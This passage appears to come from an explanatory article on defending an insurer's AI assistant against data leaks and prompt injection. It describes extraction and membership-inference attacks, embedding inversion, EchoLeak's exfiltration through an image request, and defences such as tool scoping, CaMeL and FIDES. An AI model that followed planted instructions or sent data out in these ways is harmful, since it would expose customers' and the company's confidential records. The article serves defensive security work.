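Ordinary questions caused these leaks without anyone planting anything, because different departments mention the same suppliers and systems. The leak rate was highest where documents shared the most names. On the invented documents, each question brought in about 16 to 19 unauthorised items on average, out of roughly 110. Thornton counted items in the context, so the study doesn't show how many would have appeared in an answer.

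The check at every link added very little delay, but it relies on the system, rather than the person uploading a document, to assign the labels. Thornton reports that the check still prevented every leak when up to 5% of labels were wrong, but Liu and colleagues describe such systems as vulnerable when 5% to 10% are wrong.

OWASP's 2025 list of the main risks for language-model applications includes an entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, LLM08. The entry recommends stores that enforce permissions on embeddings, but Thornton notes that it doesn't cover graphs.

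The person asking may not be the only one who reads the answer. A handler may ask the assistant to draft an email to a customer and copy in the repair firm. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes checking the permissions of everyone who will receive the text before any of it reaches the model. The permitted documents are then

D(handler) ∩ D(customer) ∩ D(firm)

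where D is the set of documents each of them may read. A note about the customer's health would be left out because the firm may not read it, even though the handler and the customer may.

### What an unscoped index reveals

Someone who can question a system may be able to copy much of its corpus. *LeakDojo* (2026) describes attackers who know nothing about how the system works and try to extract as many passages as possible with a limited number of questions. Blocking exact quotation doesn't stop them. Liu and colleagues added a filter that removed any copied run of eight words, then let an automated attacker adapt its questions to the answers. The attacker recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after one question and 48.3% after three.

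Graphs can make extraction easier, since they store facts about people in a compact form. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that an attack on the Enron emails recovered about 74% of the targeted names and relationships from a graph system and almost none from an ordinary one. But the graph system revealed very little of the original wording.

An attacker may only need to learn whether a record exists. Xu and colleagues describe attacks in which the attacker asks questions the system can answer only if a certain document is in the corpus. At the insurer, confirming that someone has a claim file on storm damage could be enough to make a fraudulent phone call convincing.

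Stolen embeddings can reveal text too, because an attacker can train a model to turn them back into words. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which such reconstructions scored 83 on BLEU, a measure of matching wording that runs from 0 to 100. Encrypting the embeddings in a way that preserved the distances between them reduced the score to 12. But a model trained on ordinary embeddings would be expected to fail on encrypted ones, even if the encryption were weak. If the encryption were only a rotation, an attacker who knew the text of enough stored passages could work out the rotation, and 384 suitable passages would be enough for embeddings of 384 numbers.

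### Why document permissions would not have stopped EchoLeak

EchoLeak would have passed every check on document access, because Copilot searched with the victim's own permissions, and she could read both the attacker's email and the confidential files. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the general point that a document anyone may read can contain instructions, and that once the model has read them, the permission rules don't control what it writes.

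The check on recipients would also have failed unless the software treated web addresses as recipients, because the data went out in an image request rather than a message.

Document permissions can limit how much data a planted instruction exposes. Suppose an insurer's claims handler may read 40,000 claim files, but the AI assistant can retrieve only the file for the claim open on her screen. A planted instruction could then expose that one file, rather than all 40,000. The insurer would have to scope access by task as well as by user, and the handler would have to open each claim before asking about it.

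### Limiting what the assistant can do

An operator can apply the same idea to actions. This is how the insurer might scope four common tasks:

| Task | Documents | Tools that send or change data | Permitted destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a coverage question | Approved policy pages | None | The handler's screen, as plain text |
| Summarise a customer's email | That email and the customer's claim | None | The handler's screen, as plain text |
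| Email a customer about a claim | That claim | Email | The customer's address on the claim |
| Pay a repair firm | The claim and the invoice | Payments | The account on file, after a person confirms |

Credentials should match the task. For a question about one claim, the claims system could issue a token that can read only that claim and expires after ten minutes. The short expiry helps most if the token is stolen, for example by a malicious connector. It does little against a planted instruction, which takes effect while the token is still valid. The token's narrow permissions provide the protection in that case.

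When separate tools handle reading and writing, the operator can leave out the writing tools. With its added connectors, the insurer's assistant had six sources that outsiders could write to and four tools that could send or change data, giving 24 possible attack paths. A session that only answers questions needs none of the four tools, and without them it has no such paths. This works only if the reading tools cannot send anything out. A tool that opens any web address can send data out, as the attack on Atlassian's Rovo showed.

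Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a simple version of this in *AgentDojo*, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Before reading any outside data, the model chose which tools it would need, and the software removed the rest. This reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from about 58% to under 8%. The method can't help when the task and the attack need the same tools, which was true of 17% of the test cases. An assistant asked to email a customer, for example, needs a tool that could also email an attacker.

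A list of permitted destinations covers that case if it is narrow enough. Copilot's list of permitted image domains failed against EchoLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks because it included services that forwarded requests to other servers. An exact email address taken from the claim record is safer than a whole domain. But if a dishonest customer or repair firm has an address on the claim, the list permits sending data to the attacker.

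A person can confirm the details of the riskiest actions. The confirmation screen should show the recipient, amount and attachments from the pending action itself, because a planted instruction could influence any summary the model wrote. Confirmation would not have stopped EchoLeak, since loading an image doesn't normally require approval.

The operator can also remove sensitive tools as soon as the model has read untrusted text. The handler's session might start with every tool and lose email, payments and web access when the assistant opens a message from the mailbox. This is easy to enforce, but it stops the assistant from reading a customer's email and then answering it, which is a large part of the job. The handler could start a new session and type in the facts needed for the reply, but that would be much less convenient.

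### Tracking data through one request

More precise designs record where each piece of data came from, so the assistant can use an outsider's text without following instructions in it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, CaMeL, which builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use one model to plan and another to read.

Suppose the handler asks the assistant to email a customer the amount that the repair firm has invoiced. The firm's email contains the invoice and a planted instruction to send the claim file to an outside address. In CaMeL, the planning model receives only the handler's request, and writes a short program:

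1. Find the firm's latest email about this claim.
2. Ask the reading model for the invoice amount, as a number.
3. Look up the customer's address in the claims system.
4. Email the amount to that address.

The reading model receives the email, including the planted instruction, but it has no tools and can only return a number. The planning model has already written the program, which has no step for sending the claim file, so the instruction has no effect.

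CaMeL's software also attaches labels to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. When it combines several values, the result keeps all their sources, and only people who may read every one of them may read it:

readers(result) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2) ∩ …

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's email | The firm | Claims staff and the firm |
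| Invoice amount | The firm | Claims staff and the firm |
| Customer's address | The claims system | Claims staff and the customer |
| Message with the amount in it | The insurer and the firm | Claims staff and the firm |

Before sending the message, the software checks these labels against the insurer's policy. It would block this message because the customer isn't a permitted reader. To allow it, the insurer needs an explicit rule that customers may know the amounts invoiced on their own claims. If the email had changed the recipient to the attacker's address, the check would also block the message.

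Microsoft's FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*) uses similar labels but lets the planning model work one step at a time. The software can store the firm's email in a variable and give the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can then call a separate model to extract the amount. If the planning model has to read the email itself, the software marks all the model's later actions as influenced by an outsider, and the policy can block payments or emails. This is a more selective version of removing tools after the assistant has read untrusted text.

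The two designs suit different requests. CaMeL has trouble with "do what the customer asks in this email", because nobody can write the program without reading the email. FIDES can continue after reading it, but it then permits fewer actions.

### Results, costs and what remains

CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo with its guarantees in force, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% an undefended system completed. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. On the same benchmark, Costa and colleagues found that FIDES completed more tasks securely when it hid text in variables than when it used labels alone.

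These designs have to justify their costs against models that now resist most planted instructions without them. At Claude Opus 5's rate of 0.2% for a single attempt, and with the retrieval rate (40%) and exit rate (90%) from the earlier example, the theft rate is

0.40 × 0.002 × 0.90 = 0.00072

or about seven thefts per 10,000 questions. If a narrow list of destinations lowered the exit rate to 5%, it would be 0.4 per 10,000. The makers' training reduces one factor and access scoping reduces another, so an operator gains from using both. Enforced limits also don't weaken when an attacker rewords the instruction or tries again, while a model's resistance can.

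To write its policies, the insurer has to consider 80 combinations of four tools, five types of data and four types of recipient. It can block everything by default and then allow what each common task needs, but some legitimate work will stop until someone adds a rule. Frustrated staff may ask for broad permissions, and an administrator who grants them undoes the protection. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that writing and maintaining policies is a burden for CaMeL's users.

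Asking a person whenever the policy is unclear can produce so many requests that most people would stop reading them closely. If 200 handlers each approve 50 actions a day, they approve 10,000 between them, and a handler would have to notice a malicious action among thousands of routine ones. The insurer could require approval only for unusual actions, such as a payment to a new account. If those were one action in 50, each handler would get one request a day and might read it closely.

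These controls on actions do not stop false statements. In the invoice example, the firm can state £4,800 when the real figure is £480, and CaMeL will deliver it correctly to the customer. CaMeL is not designed to stop attacks that change only the text of an answer, such as a misleading summary. A planted email that says burst pipes are excluded can also mislead the customer without using a tool, because the handler reads the answer aloud.

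The insurer can limit retrieval for coverage questions to approved policy pages, so that a stranger's email can't be retrieved however closely it matches the question. The assistant would then miss a correction sent by email until someone updated the wiki. That delay is probably acceptable, since the policy's terms shouldn't depend on what the mailbox contains. The restriction doesn't work for questions about what a customer or repair firm has said, because the policy pages can't answer them.
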